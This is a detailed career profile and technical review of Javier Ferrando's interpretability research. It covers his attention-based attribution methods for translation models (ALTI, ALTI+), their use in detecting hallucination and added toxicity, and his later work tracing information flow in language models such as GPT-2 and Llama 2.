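# Javier Ferrando: career and research, from machine translation to hallucination in language models

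## Ferrando's career and the ideas his work builds on

Javier Ferrando (full name Javier Ferrando Monsonís) is a researcher in interpretability, which tries to explain why a model behaves as it does. He studies the inner workings of Transformers, the neural network design behind modern translation systems and chatbots. He started with translation models at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona, where he developed methods for tracing which words a model relies on. Around 2023 he moved to large language models. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues searched the internals of these models for signs that they recognise a person, film, song or city, and found signals that affect whether a model answers a question or declines it.

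dblp's *Javier Ferrando*, his entry in an online bibliography of computer science, runs from 2020 to January 2026 and comes to eighteen works if a preprint and its published version count once. Marta R. Costa-jussà, a machine translation researcher, co-wrote ten of them. (The chemist in madrimasd's *Javier Ferrando Ferrero*, who makes porous metal-organic materials at IMDEA Energía, is someone else.)

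### From scanned documents to translation

His first paper, from June 2020, is about sorting scanned pages by type and has little to do with his later work. Its eight authors include Jordi Torres and the computer architect Mateo Valero, founding director of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The group showed that EfficientNet, a family of light image-recognition networks, could beat earlier results from much heavier networks on a standard collection of documents. They also combined the image model's predictions with those of BERT, an early Transformer language model that read the text on the page, and sped up training by spreading it over several processors.

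By December of that year Ferrando was working with Costa-jussà. In their first joint paper, written with Carlos Escolano and three others, they studied whether the architecture of a multilingual translation system affects its gender bias. Systems with a separate encoder and decoder for each language were less biased than a system that shares them across languages. To find out why, the group examined the models' word vectors and attention patterns, which was already a form of interpretability work.

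The UPC Machine Translation group, part of the university's Department of Computer Science, dates from 2002. It first built statistical systems and later neural ones. The group prioritizes covering many languages and regularly submits its systems to international evaluations. Ferrando and five co-authors wrote the university's entry to the 2021 round of WMT, the field's main annual competition.

His doctorate at UPC grew out of this work. Costa-jussà very probably supervised it, since she is the last-named author, by convention the senior one, on seven of their joint papers. There seems to be no public thesis record to confirm this or name a co-supervisor. The two wrote the first of the doctoral papers in 2021, on what attention weights can and cannot explain about a translation model. Gerard Gállego joined for four papers between 2022 and 2023, including the one that introduced ALTI, Ferrando's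 method for scoring how much each input word contributes. Belen Alastruey worked with Ferrando to extend that method to full translation models, and the two shared first authorship of a study of speech translation. They found that much of the attention in the model's encoder stays close to the current position, and that the model could skip attention to distant positions without losing quality.

### Three internships and a change of subject

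Ferrando's homepage, *Javier Ferrando*, as it stood in September 2025, lists three research internships during his doctorate: with the Books Science team at Amazon, the machine translation team at Apple, and FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. The page gives no dates, but his publications suggest rough dates for two of them. A September 2023 paper with Matthias Sperber and three others appears to come from the Apple internship. It used large language models to write test sentences for translation systems, along with sets of acceptable answers, and exposed bugs that ordinary accuracy scores had missed. Nothing in the bibliography seems to come from the Amazon internship.

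The FAIR internship probably led to his three papers with Elena Voita, an interpretability researcher, in which he moved from translation to large language models. The first, also from September 2023, examined single neurons in these models. The next two, from the spring of 2024, traced how information travels through such a model and turned the method into an interactive tool. Weeks later, he published the *Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a long survey of the field, with the interpretability researchers Gabriele Sarti and Arianna Bisazza and with Costa-jussà. His last paper with Costa-jussà, from October 2024, compared how one model handles subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. By then he was no longer researching translation, though he was still interested in working with several languages.

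Ferrando says he also worked as a teaching assistant on several courses in UPC's computer science and telecommunications departments. The university's repository lists him and Escolano as contributors to Ruiz Wilson's (2024) master's thesis, *Analysis of neurons in a transformer neural machine translation model*, in the field where it normally records supervisors. The thesis combines the two halves of Ferrando's career by applying the neuron-level approach of his first paper with Voita to a translation model.

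### MATS and Neel Nanda's stream

In the summer of 2024, while still a doctoral student, Ferrando joined ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors who work on AI safety. MATS lists both of his papers from the programme under its Summer 2024 cohort, which had about 90 scholars, 40 mentors and a ten-week research phase in Berkeley, California.

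Each fellow joins a "stream", a group with its own research agenda made up of one or more mentors and the people they supervise. Fellows work full-time, choose their direction with their mentor and become more independent over time. Those who do well can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and MATS reports that roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received one. It is unclear whether Ferrando did. For the Winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing and free housing, but the terms in 2024 may have differed.

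Ferrando's mentor was Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour through its internal computations. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, about 60 scholars have passed through his MATS stream. The stream now picks problems by working backwards from what safety will require once AI reaches human level, and uses whatever method suits the problem, from studying a model's internals to reading its written reasoning. Since mid-2024 Nanda has grown more pessimistic about attempts to understand networks in full and more hopeful about practical uses such as monitoring.

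Ferrando arrived just as that shift began, and his two papers with Nanda happen to fall on either side of it. The entity study looks for a mechanism, while its successor, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), trains simple classifiers on a model's internal vectors to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes. Ferrando has not said in print that he shares Nanda's outlook, and the two papers are not enough to infer it.

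Oscar Obeso of ETH Zürich, the other MATS fellow on the entity study, contributed equally with Ferrando. With Andy Arditi, Nanda and others, Obeso had shown that a single direction in a chat model's internal vectors controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. The entity study addresses a similar question about refusals that stem from ignorance. The fourth author, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a colleague of Nanda's at Google DeepMind, had led the development of the type of sparse autoencoder that the study used. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal vectors into parts that are easier to read.

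Ferrando and colleagues say in their acknowledgements that Ferrando was supported by a fellowship for attracting talent under "Generación D", an initiative of the Spanish public body Red.es and the ministry for digital transformation, with money from the European Union's NextGenerationEU recovery funds. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with large-scale risks to humanity, supported parts of the study itself.

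### Last known role and views on safety

The same paper lists two affiliations for Ferrando, UPC and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. His homepage in September 2025 described him as a research engineer at the Center and a final-year doctoral student, which is his last documented role. No record of a thesis defence or a later employer appears to be public, so he may have since finished the doctorate or moved. The paper by Obeso and colleagues, also from September 2025, lists no affiliation for him.

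Ferrando's newest item in dblp, as of late February 2026, is a January 2026 preprint with Sergi Masip, Gido van de Ven and Tinne Tuytelaars. It applies mechanistic interpretability to continual learning, the problem of teaching a network new tasks without making it forget old ones.

Ferrando has said very little about AI safety under his own name. His homepage describes his current research as mechanistic interpretability of large language models, "with special interest in improving their safety", and there seems to be no talk, interview or essay in which he goes further. There is a bit more in his joint papers, though the views in them are shared with his co-authors. Ferrando and colleagues are concerned that false output limits the use of language models where facts are crucial, as in healthcare. Obeso and colleagues give medical consultations and legal advice as cases where a fabricated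 detail can do serious harm. Both arguments treat safety as reliability, and neither depends on a view about AI systems that deceive people or escape human control.

### How a Transformer completes a sentence

Almost everything Ferrando has published since 2021 depends on a few ideas, which the sentence "Michael Jordan played basketball in Chicago" can illustrate.

A language model reads and writes text as **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that each word here is one token (an unusual surname might take three or four). The model receives the first five tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming sixth. A good model gives "Chicago" a high probability.

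To get there, the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of **layers**, often several dozen, each with two parts. The first part is **attention**, the only place where information moves from one token to another. It consists of several "heads" that work in parallel. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight for every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

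$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i$ (the "query") is a vector computed from token $i$, $k_j$ (the "key") is one computed from token $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. The attention weights are positive and add up to one. The head uses them to take a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the "values", which carry the content. At the word "in", for instance, a head might place a weight of 0.7 on "Jordan" and so retrieve any information that earlier layers had stored there about the player's team. The second part of the layer, the feed-forward block, then processes each token separately.

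Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, leaving aside some rescaling steps, a layer $l$ does this:

$$x_i^{(l+1)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

This running total is called the **residual stream**. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the stream at the final token, "in". That position began with no information about basketball players, so anything about Jordan must have reached it through attention. Transformers are unusually open to study because the stream is a sum. Researchers can split it into its terms to see what each head or block contributed, or add a term of their own and see how the prediction changes.

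The translation models Ferrando first studied have two such stacks. The encoder reads the whole source sentence, such as "Michael Jordan jugó al baloncesto en Chicago", with attention running in both directions. The decoder writes the English one token at a time, attending to both the source and the target prefix, which is the part of the translation it has already written.

**Attribution** means scoring each input token, or each component of the model, by how much it contributed to a prediction. If the model predicts "Chicago", one would expect "Jordan" to score high and "in" to get some credit, because a place should come next. Some methods delete a token and measure how far the probability of the prediction falls. Others use calculus to measure how sensitive the output is to each input. Ferrando's methods mostly split the vectors inside the model into the shares that different tokens contributed.

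Attention weights don't reliably show how much each input token contributes to a model's output, although many researchers have read them as attribution scores. A token can receive a large weight but contribute almost nothing because its value vector is close to zero. And after a few layers, the vector at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan" also contains information from "Michael".

The last idea is **hallucination**, which has two meanings in Ferrando's work. In translation, it means output that is detached from the source, as when the Spanish sentence about Jordan is translated into a fluent English sentence about hotel parking. For language models, Ferrando and colleagues use the word for fluent text that is factually wrong or that the available information does not support, and they concentrate on questions whose answers the model does not have. If the made-up player Wilson Brown takes Jordan's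 place, a model that completes the sentence with "Denver" has hallucinated. A checker can catch the first kind just by comparing the output with the source sentence. The second kind has no source to compare with, so the checker needs either outside evidence or some sign within the model that it is guessing.

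## Tracing which words a translation model relies on

A translation model's decoder draws on both the source sentence and the target prefix. If $x$ is the source and $y$ a translation of $T$ tokens, the model gives the translation the probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the target prefix at step $t$. For "Michael Jordan jugó al baloncesto en Chicago", the main evidence for "basketball" is "baloncesto". The word "in" is easier to guess from the English alone. The balance matters, because a model that relies only on its own prefix can write fluent English about anything at all.

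In each decoder layer, self-attention first gathers information from the prefix. Cross-attention then brings in information from the encoder's representation of the source sentence, and the layer adds it to the residual stream. In most of his translation papers, Ferrando tries to measure how much of a prediction comes from the source sentence and how much from the prefix.

### Attention that goes to the full stop

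One simple way to explain a translation is to find, for each English word, the Spanish word with the largest cross-attention weight. Ferrando's early gender-bias study used attention as evidence in a similar way. In the less biased systems, attention spread more widely and the word vectors held more information about gender. However, the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) had already given reasons to doubt such explanations, collecting findings that attention weights in translation models are often erratic and differ a lot from ordinary word alignments.

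Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, looked for the reason. They trained a six-layer German–English model on 1.9 million sentence pairs and compared its attention with human alignments for 508 pairs, using the alignment error rate, where 0% means full agreement. Picking the source token with the largest average attention weight gave an error rate of 47.7%.

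In the layer that aligned best, 60.6% of the mistakes linked an English word to the German sentence's final punctuation mark or its end-of-sentence token, neither of which helps much in choosing a word. The model had learned to give one of these tokens a value vector of almost zero length. This was usually the end-of-sentence token, but in one of five training runs it was the punctuation mark. Attention to that token brings in almost nothing from the source sentence, so the model has to base its prediction on the prefix.

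To check this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little random noise to the source embeddings (the vectors that enter the model), left the prefix alone, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. They then repeated the test with noise in the prefix and the source unchanged. In "ladies and gentlemen", the word "gentlemen" depended heavily on the prefix, especially "ladies", and its attention went largely to the final tokens. The same held more broadly for words that grammar makes predictable. Across the test set, 49.1% of adpositions, such as "of" and "by", gave more than half their attention to the final tokens, compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numerals.

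The proposed fix sets the attention to the final tokens to zero and weights each head by its influence on the output. This cut the error rate from 47.7% to 38.5%, and nearly all of the gain came from zeroing the attention, which reached 39.3% by itself. Matching source words with the word that has just entered the decoder, instead of the word about to come out, improves alignments further. With that change, the fix cut the error rate from 29.8% to 22.1%, close to the 21.0% of GIZA++, a dedicated statistical aligner. So the model was usually attending to the right word too, but with a smaller weight.

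Ferrando and Costa-jussà concluded that cross-attention is well suited to explaining translation models. That seems too favorable, since the attention weights can only be understood together with the value vectors. Ferrando's next method includes these vectors from the start.

### How ALTI splits a vector into shares

In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions). They developed it on encoder-only models such as BERT. It covers what they call the attention block, which consists of the attention heads, the residual connection that carries each token's old vector forward, and layer normalisation, which rescales the result.

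The first step is to write the block's output as a sum with one term per token. For position $i$, the output is

$$y_i = \mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_j \sum_h W_O^h A_{ij}^h W_V^h x_j + b_O + x_i\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is token $j$'s vector on entering the layer and $A_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight in head $h$. The matrix $W_V^h$ produces the value vectors, $W_O^h$ maps the head's result back to the residual stream, and $b_O$ is a constant. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its input. Everything else it does is a linear map $L$ plus a constant, so it can act on each term of the sum separately:

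$$y_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \text{constants}$$

$$T_i(x_j) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, L \sum_h W_O^h A_{ij}^h W_V^h x_j \quad (j \neq i)$$

When $j = i$, the old vector $x_i$ is added to the sum before $L$ is applied. The transformed vector $T_i(x_j)$ is token $j$'s contribution to position $i$.

Goro Kobayashi and colleagues had derived this split in 2021, and they scored each token by the length (Euclidean norm) of its transformed vector. Ferrando and colleagues replaced length with closeness to the output. They take the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two vectors entry by entry, and turn it into a share:

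$$d_{ij} = \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1$$

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - d_{ik})}$$

With this cut-off, a token gets credit only if its vector is closer to the output than a vector of zeros, which lies at a distance of exactly $\lVert y_i \rVert_1$ from the output.

Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 0). Ignoring the constants, the output is their sum, (3, 3), which has a Manhattan length of 6.

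| Vector | Distance to (3, 3) | 6 minus distance | ALTI share | Share by Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | 0.49 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 0.35 |
| (−1, 0) | 7 | −1, so 0 | 0 | 0.16 |

The vector (−1, 0) pulls against the result, yet the norm gives it 16% of the credit just for having some length. ALTI gives it none. (ALTI has no negative scores, so it cannot distinguish a token that worked against the output from one that did nothing.)

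Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, the output vectors of these models tend to point in similar directions, while the transformed vectors vary much more in direction, especially in early layers, so a vector's direction carries information that its length leaves out. Second, a few entries in these vectors are far larger than the rest. The Euclidean norm squares every entry, so these outliers dominate the result. The Manhattan distance is less sensitive to them.

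The last step combines the layers. The shares in layer $l$ form a matrix $C^l$ whose rows each add up to 1, and the product of these matrices traces the output back to the original input:

$$R^l = C^l \cdot C^{l-1} \cdots C^1$$

If 0.6 of the vector for "Chicago" comes from "Jordan" in layer 2, and 0.5 of the vector for "Jordan" came from "Michael" in layer 1, then "Michael" contributes 0.3 of the vector for "Chicago" through that path. Multiplying the layers' matrices adds up the contributions from all such paths. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema had proposed this multiplication in 2020, calling it attention rollout. They used raw attention weights and assumed that the residual connection always counts for half.

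Scores for a single layer can also be useful. In the speech-translation study with Alastruey, the group used them to see which positions the encoder drew on in each layer and to decide how wide a window of attention each layer needed. Full attention takes a lot of computation for speech because the amount grows with the square of the input's length.

### Does ALTI find the words that matter?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by deleting words. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the probability of the predicted class after removing the highest-scoring tokens:

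$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k \in B} \big( f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{:k\%}) \big)$$

Here $f$ is that probability, $r_{:k\%}$ is the top $k$ per cent of tokens, and $B$ is the set 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50. A large drop is good. Sufficiency instead keeps only the top tokens, so a small drop is good.

The tests covered BERT, its compressed version DistilBERT, and RoBERTa, a retrained variant. Three datasets asked for the sentiment of a review, and the fourth asked whether a hidden verb should be singular or plural. These are the results for BERT, where "best rival" is the strongest of the seven other methods on that measure:

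| Dataset | Comp., ALTI | Comp., best rival | Suff., ALTI | Suff., best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 0.317 | 0.223 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 0.308 | 0.214 | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.255 | 0.118 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.372 | 0.317 | 0.088 | 0.145 |

ALTI scored best in every comparison except for a tie on Yelp. Another table in the paper lists ALTI's comprehensiveness on Yelp as 0.221, which would still be well ahead. On SST-2, ALTI also led for RoBERTa, by 0.269 to 0.231, and for DistilBERT, by 0.332 to 0.295. Attention rollout scored only 0.074 with BERT on SST-2.

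Switching from length to distance accounts for most of this improvement. With Kobayashi's norms in place of ALTI's shares, the same multiplication scored 0.134 for BERT on SST-2. Using Euclidean distance raised the score to 0.300, and Manhattan distance raised it to 0.317. ALTI also gave more consistent explanations than gradient-based methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

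However, ALTI stops before the final classifier, so it gives one set of scores per input and can't distinguish words that support "positive" from words that support "negative". It also leaves out the feed-forward block, which can change a token's vector substantially after attention.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) addresses the second point with a method called Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero but leaves the queries and keys alone, so the attention pattern stays the same. The method then recomputes the whole layer, including the feed-forward block, and uses the change in every other token's output to measure how much that output depends on the zeroed token.

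The tests used sentences in which one cue word settles the grammar, as "pictures" does in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". Within single layers of BERT, Value Zeroing pointed to the cue word more strongly than any earlier score that measures how tokens mix. Across layers, its scores also tracked how easily a classifier could read singular or plural from the hidden verb's vector, with a rank correlation of 0.65, compared with −0.01 for ALTI's single-layer scores. ALTI did better with all layers combined, but its scores still correlated less than Value Zeroing's with the effect of blanking out each word, at 0.17 versus 0.26 in the original BERT and 0.19 versus 0.31 in a version trained on the task.

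This is good evidence against reading much into ALTI's scores for a single layer. The comparison across all layers is less decisive, because even the highest correlations are low, and Value Zeroing, which works by removing information, may have an advantage in a test that also removes information. ALTI also takes less compute, since it needs no recomputation for each token.

### ALTI+ and the target prefix

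The original ALTI could not handle a translation model, because cross-attention brings in a second text. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) solved this with ALTI+, in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*. ALTI+ splits the output of cross-attention into one vector for each source position and one for the residual stream, which represents the entire prefix, and scores them all by distance as before. It then divides the residual stream's share among the prefix tokens in proportion to their contributions in self-attention.

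Suppose the residual accounts for 40% of the vector in some layer as the model is about to write "Jordan", and "Michael" supplied three quarters of what self-attention produced. "Michael" then gets 0.3, and the Spanish words share 0.6. To follow source words through the entire model, ALTI+ updates their shares from one decoder layer to the next:

$$R^l = C^l_{\text{prefix}}\, R^{l-1} + C^l_{\text{source}}\, C^{\text{enc}}$$

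The first term is source information that earlier decoder layers had already passed to the prefix positions. The second is source information that enters through cross-attention in the current layer, traced back through the encoder with the matrix $C^{\text{enc}}$. Adding up the shares of all the source words gives the **source contribution**, which measures how much a predicted token relies on the source sentence.

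Ferrando and colleagues applied this to a German–English model and to M2M, a multilingual model for 100 languages. The alignment error rate of the cross-attention shares was 38.8%, almost the same as the 38.5% from 2021. This time they didn't have to specify which tokens to ignore, because a token with a near-zero value vector gets almost no credit. The new scores also supported the earlier account of the off switch, since in nearly every layer the prefix contributed a larger share when more attention went to the end-of-sentence token.

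To study hallucination, the group induced it by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix. They kept the cases in which this lowered the translation's BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a reference translation, from at least 20 to no more than 3. The source contribution dropped sharply in these cases.

Even without any disturbance, M2M's source contribution was much lower for translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa, which have little training data, than for translations from those languages into English. Ferrando and colleagues hypothesize that a prefix in a language the model handles poorly may act like a disturbed one and reduce the model's use of the source, but they say this needs more research.

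### Source contribution as a warning sign

Meta began using ALTI+ the same year. Costa-jussà had moved there and co-wrote several of the papers that used it. The first, *No Language Left Behind* (2022), presented a translation model for 200 languages. It also examined added toxicity, meaning insults or obscenities in a translation that have no counterpart in the source. Such a word might be a hallucination or a bad translation of a harmless word, and the project used ALTI+ to distinguish the two.

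Ferrando co-authored the follow-up, *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) translated 472,991 English sentences about many kinds of people into 164 languages and searched the output with lists of toxic words. Between 0% and 5% of translations contained one, depending on the language. The source contribution was low when a French translation of "I love being chubby" added a vulgar word that matched nothing in the English, and higher when a Catalan translation turned "gangly" into an insult.

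The paper reports that source contribution correlates significantly with toxicity in 84% of the languages. The test behind this figure only compares the median source contribution of toxic and non-toxic translations, and the difference was statistically significant in 84% of the languages that had any toxicity. With so many sentences, even a tiny difference can be significant, and the averages are very close. Among words that translate a description of a person, source contribution averaged 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for the others. There was no correlation across whole languages. Costa-jussà and colleagues write that low source contribution "may play some small role".

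They got a somewhat stronger signal by combining low source contribution with instability, where the translation of a description changes when only the noun beside it changes. Translations with both features made up 11.0% of all translations and 22.3% of the toxic ones. The group suggests using this signal to explain toxicity and advises against using it as a detector. *ReSeTOX* (2023), a method for reducing toxicity by adjusting attention as the model translates, also provides some evidence linking toxicity to low source contribution. It worked better where the source contribution was low, though the correlation was only −0.39 for languages with little data and −0.07 for the others.

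Detecting hallucinations directly turned out to be a better use of ALTI+. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) were the first to test it on hallucinations that nobody had deliberately provoked. They used 3,415 human-labelled German–English translations, including 323 hallucinations. They averaged the source contribution over all the words in each translation and flagged the translations with the lowest averages. The baseline was the model's confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the words it wrote.

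With the threshold set to catch 90% of translations with no connection to the source, 67.4% of the translations ALTI+ flagged were real cases, compared with 31.0% for the baseline. For all hallucinations, including partial ones, ALTI+ did slightly worse than the baseline, at 12.5% against 13.9%. Dale and colleagues think the averaging may be the cause, since a few invented words have little effect on the average when most of the words are sound. LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meaning of two sentences across languages, reached 70.3% on the first test and 25.9% on the second.

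They also used the score to repair translations, by having the model produce several alternatives and choosing the one with the highest source contribution. In a sample of 200 sentences, this raised the share of correct translations from 20% to 49% and cut hallucinations by a factor of about 2.5 to 3. COMET-QE, a model built to judge translation quality, reduced hallucinations about as well, but ALTI+ needs no extra model, which is useful for languages that have none. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues independently built a detector based on the relative contributions of tokens, and it also beat detectors that use large external models.

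A single language pair was weak evidence, however. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in 18 translation directions with human labels and found that plain log-probability detected hallucinated sentences more consistently. ALTI was better at finding the individual words that a model had invented. It was also the best method for detecting omissions when reversed to measure how much each source word had contributed to the translation. A detector built on raw attention did little better than chance at finding hallucinations. Dale and colleagues also warn that results from provoked hallucinations probably don't carry over to natural ones, which weakens the original ALTI+ experiment. *OTTAWA* (2024), a detector based on aligning words, still used both versions of ALTI as baselines.

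Ferrando's 2023 paper on behavioural testing, by contrast, tests a model's output rather than its internals. The pass rates mostly followed the usual accuracy scores. The same year, he adapted ALTI to models that simply predict the next word.

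## Following information through language models

A model that continues a text has only the preceding words to work from, with no source sentence, so the task is to explain which of those words led to the next one. ALTI explains this only partly, because it stops before the model turns a vector into a word. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues added that step in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023).

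### Why "has" and not "have"

Before it computes probabilities, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a **logit**. The logit of a word $w$ is the dot product of the last vector in the residual stream with a fixed vector $u_w$ for that word. Since the stream is a sum, the logit is one too. Leaving out constants:

$$\text{logit}_w = x^{(0)} \cdot u_w + \sum_l m^l \cdot u_w + \sum_l \sum_j T^l(x_j) \cdot u_w$$

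Here $x^{(0)}$ is the vector that enters the model at the current position, $m^l$ is the output of the feed-forward block in layer $l$, and $T^l(x_j)$ is what attention in that layer adds from position $j$. Each term adds to or subtracts from the score of $w$, so unlike ALTI's shares, these contributions can be negative.

By the middle layers, though, the vector at position $j$ holds information from several words. The group therefore used ALTI to divide each contribution among the original words, and called the result ALTI-Logit. In their illustration, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" accounts for half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so its contribution is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

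A language model can give a word a high score for many reasons, including topic, style and grammar. To isolate grammar, Ferrando and colleagues borrowed an idea from Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig and explained the difference between the scores of a correct word and a wrong one. After "A report about the Impressionists", most of the context favours "has" and "have" equally, so those contributions cancel. In GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, "report" contributed most to the preference for "has".

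They tested the method on sentences where a grammatical rule identifies the word that should matter. The measure was mean reciprocal rank: 1 if that word always gets the highest score, ½ if it always comes second, and so on. The rivals were two calculus-based (gradient) methods and one that deletes words. These are some of the results for GPT-2 Small:

| Choice the model faces | ALTI-Logit | Best rival | Random order |
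|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, subject about 4 tokens back | 0.949 | 0.617 | 0.488 |
| Verb number, subject about 16 tokens back | 0.566 | 0.433 | 0.249 |
| Which of two people receives an object | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.245 |
| "these children" or "these child" | 0.646 | 0.387 | 0.459 |
| "hated by the teachers" or "by the pie" | 0.499 | 0.751 | 0.381 |
| "Even Danielle also" or "ever" | 0.417 | 0.785 | 0.599 |

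ALTI-Logit outperformed all three other methods on 12 of the 14 test sets. With the larger GPT-2 XL, it did better on nine, tied on one and did worse on four, so the paper's claim that it aligns "consistently" better is too strong. Its clearest advantage was in sentences where the subject was far from the verb. When the cue was next to the prediction, a simpler version that ignored mixing did better.

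The test also assumes that the model follows the rule. If the model reached the right verb in some other way, an accurate explanation would score badly. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using the method alongside others as a debugging tool. Logit contributions also improved on their earlier work in translation, lowering the alignment error rate in the German–English model to 26.0%, from 38.8% with the cross-attention shares of 2022.

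### Information Flow Routes

ALTI-Logit shows which words mattered, but not the path their information took. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, represented that path as a graph. Each node is one token's vector after an attention block or a feed-forward block. Each edge is an input to that node: the token's previous vector, the output of a feed-forward block, or what the attention heads carried over from another token.

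The algorithm works backwards from the prediction:

1. Start at the vector from which the model predicts the next token.
2. Score every edge that enters it, using ALTI's measure of closeness to the sum.
3. Keep the edges whose score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat from the node at the other end of each surviving edge until none remain.

Suppose the model is completing "Michael Jordan played basketball in". If attention in some layer brings in a vector from "Jordan" that scores 0.12, the method keeps that edge and continues the search from "Jordan", where it may find an edge from "Michael". It discards an edge from "played" that scores 0.01. The scores are local, since the method does not multiply them through the layers as ALTI does.

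The usual alternative is **activation patching**, which changes the model's internal values and watches what happens. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, for instance a singular and a plural subject. The researcher runs the model on both, then reruns it on one prompt $x$ while replacing the output of a component $c$ with its value from the other prompt, $\tilde{x}$:

$$\text{effect of } c = m\big(x \mid c = c(\tilde{x})\big) - m(x)$$

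The measure $m$ is often the difference between two logits. If replacing one head's output moves the prediction from "have" towards "has", that head affects the choice. Researchers repeat this test for every component, or every connection between components, to find a **circuit**, a small set of parts that together carry out the task.

Patching takes time because it reruns the model repeatedly. On 50 examples of one task, ACDC, an automated patching method, took 8 minutes on one graphics processor. Information Flow Routes took 5 seconds, because it needs only a single run of the model and no matching prompt.

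### What attribution leaves out

The method is fast because it does not test the connections in its graph. Ferrando and Voita treat the attention weights as constants, so the graph shows what a head carried from "Jordan" but not why it attended to "Jordan". They also fix the scale used in layer normalisation. An edge's score measures its share of a vector, not whether it helped or hurt the final answer. A small contribution can also fall below the threshold even if a later component reacts strongly to it.

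Their main reply is that the routes recover circuits already known from patching. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be completed with "Mary", and other researchers had mapped the heads in GPT-2 Small that produce this answer. Most of those heads appeared in the routes, along with several general-purpose heads, which largely disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for a contrasting prompt.

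They also argue that patching is less objective than it looks. One known circuit completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The researchers who found it used a starting year ending in 01 as the contrast. But that prompt still requires a comparison, since 00 would be wrong, and the routes for the two prompts were similar. With a year ending in 00, the heads responsible for the comparison became less important. Self-repair also causes problems for patching, because later parts of a model compensate for the part a researcher has disturbed.

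These are good reasons to distrust a single patching experiment, but attribution still isn't a causal test. *The Same But Different* (2024) used both methods and reached consistent conclusions, though it noted that Information Flow Routes tends to find larger and more generic circuits. This makes it useful for finding candidates, which patching can then check.

### Inside Llama 2

Because the method works on any text, Ferrando and Voita could study which model components matter in general. They ran Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, on 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text. Heads that look at the previous token were by far the most important in most layers that had them. Other influential heads, in the lower layers, joined the pieces of words that the model had split into several tokens. For function words such as "the" and "of", the pattern of important components was regular enough to reveal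 the part of speech. The patterns for nouns and verbs overlapped much more.

The vector for the first full stop in a text passed almost unchanged through most of the network, and later tokens attended to it as if it were the special token that marks the beginning of a text. This happened even when the full stop only ended an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas". Whether this quirk causes errors is an open question.

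Some heads were specialised. Those that mattered most for addition ranked among the least important on web text, and other heads stood out for computer code or for languages other than English. A few were active for addition but not subtraction, or the reverse. No head specialised in a single foreign language, perhaps because Llama 2 was trained on too little text in each. One code head's weights favoured words like "iOS", "Xcode" and "iPhone", which fits the role inferred from the routes. Ferrando and Voita did not disable these heads to see whether performance on the matching tasks fell, so it is not known whether those tasks depend on them.

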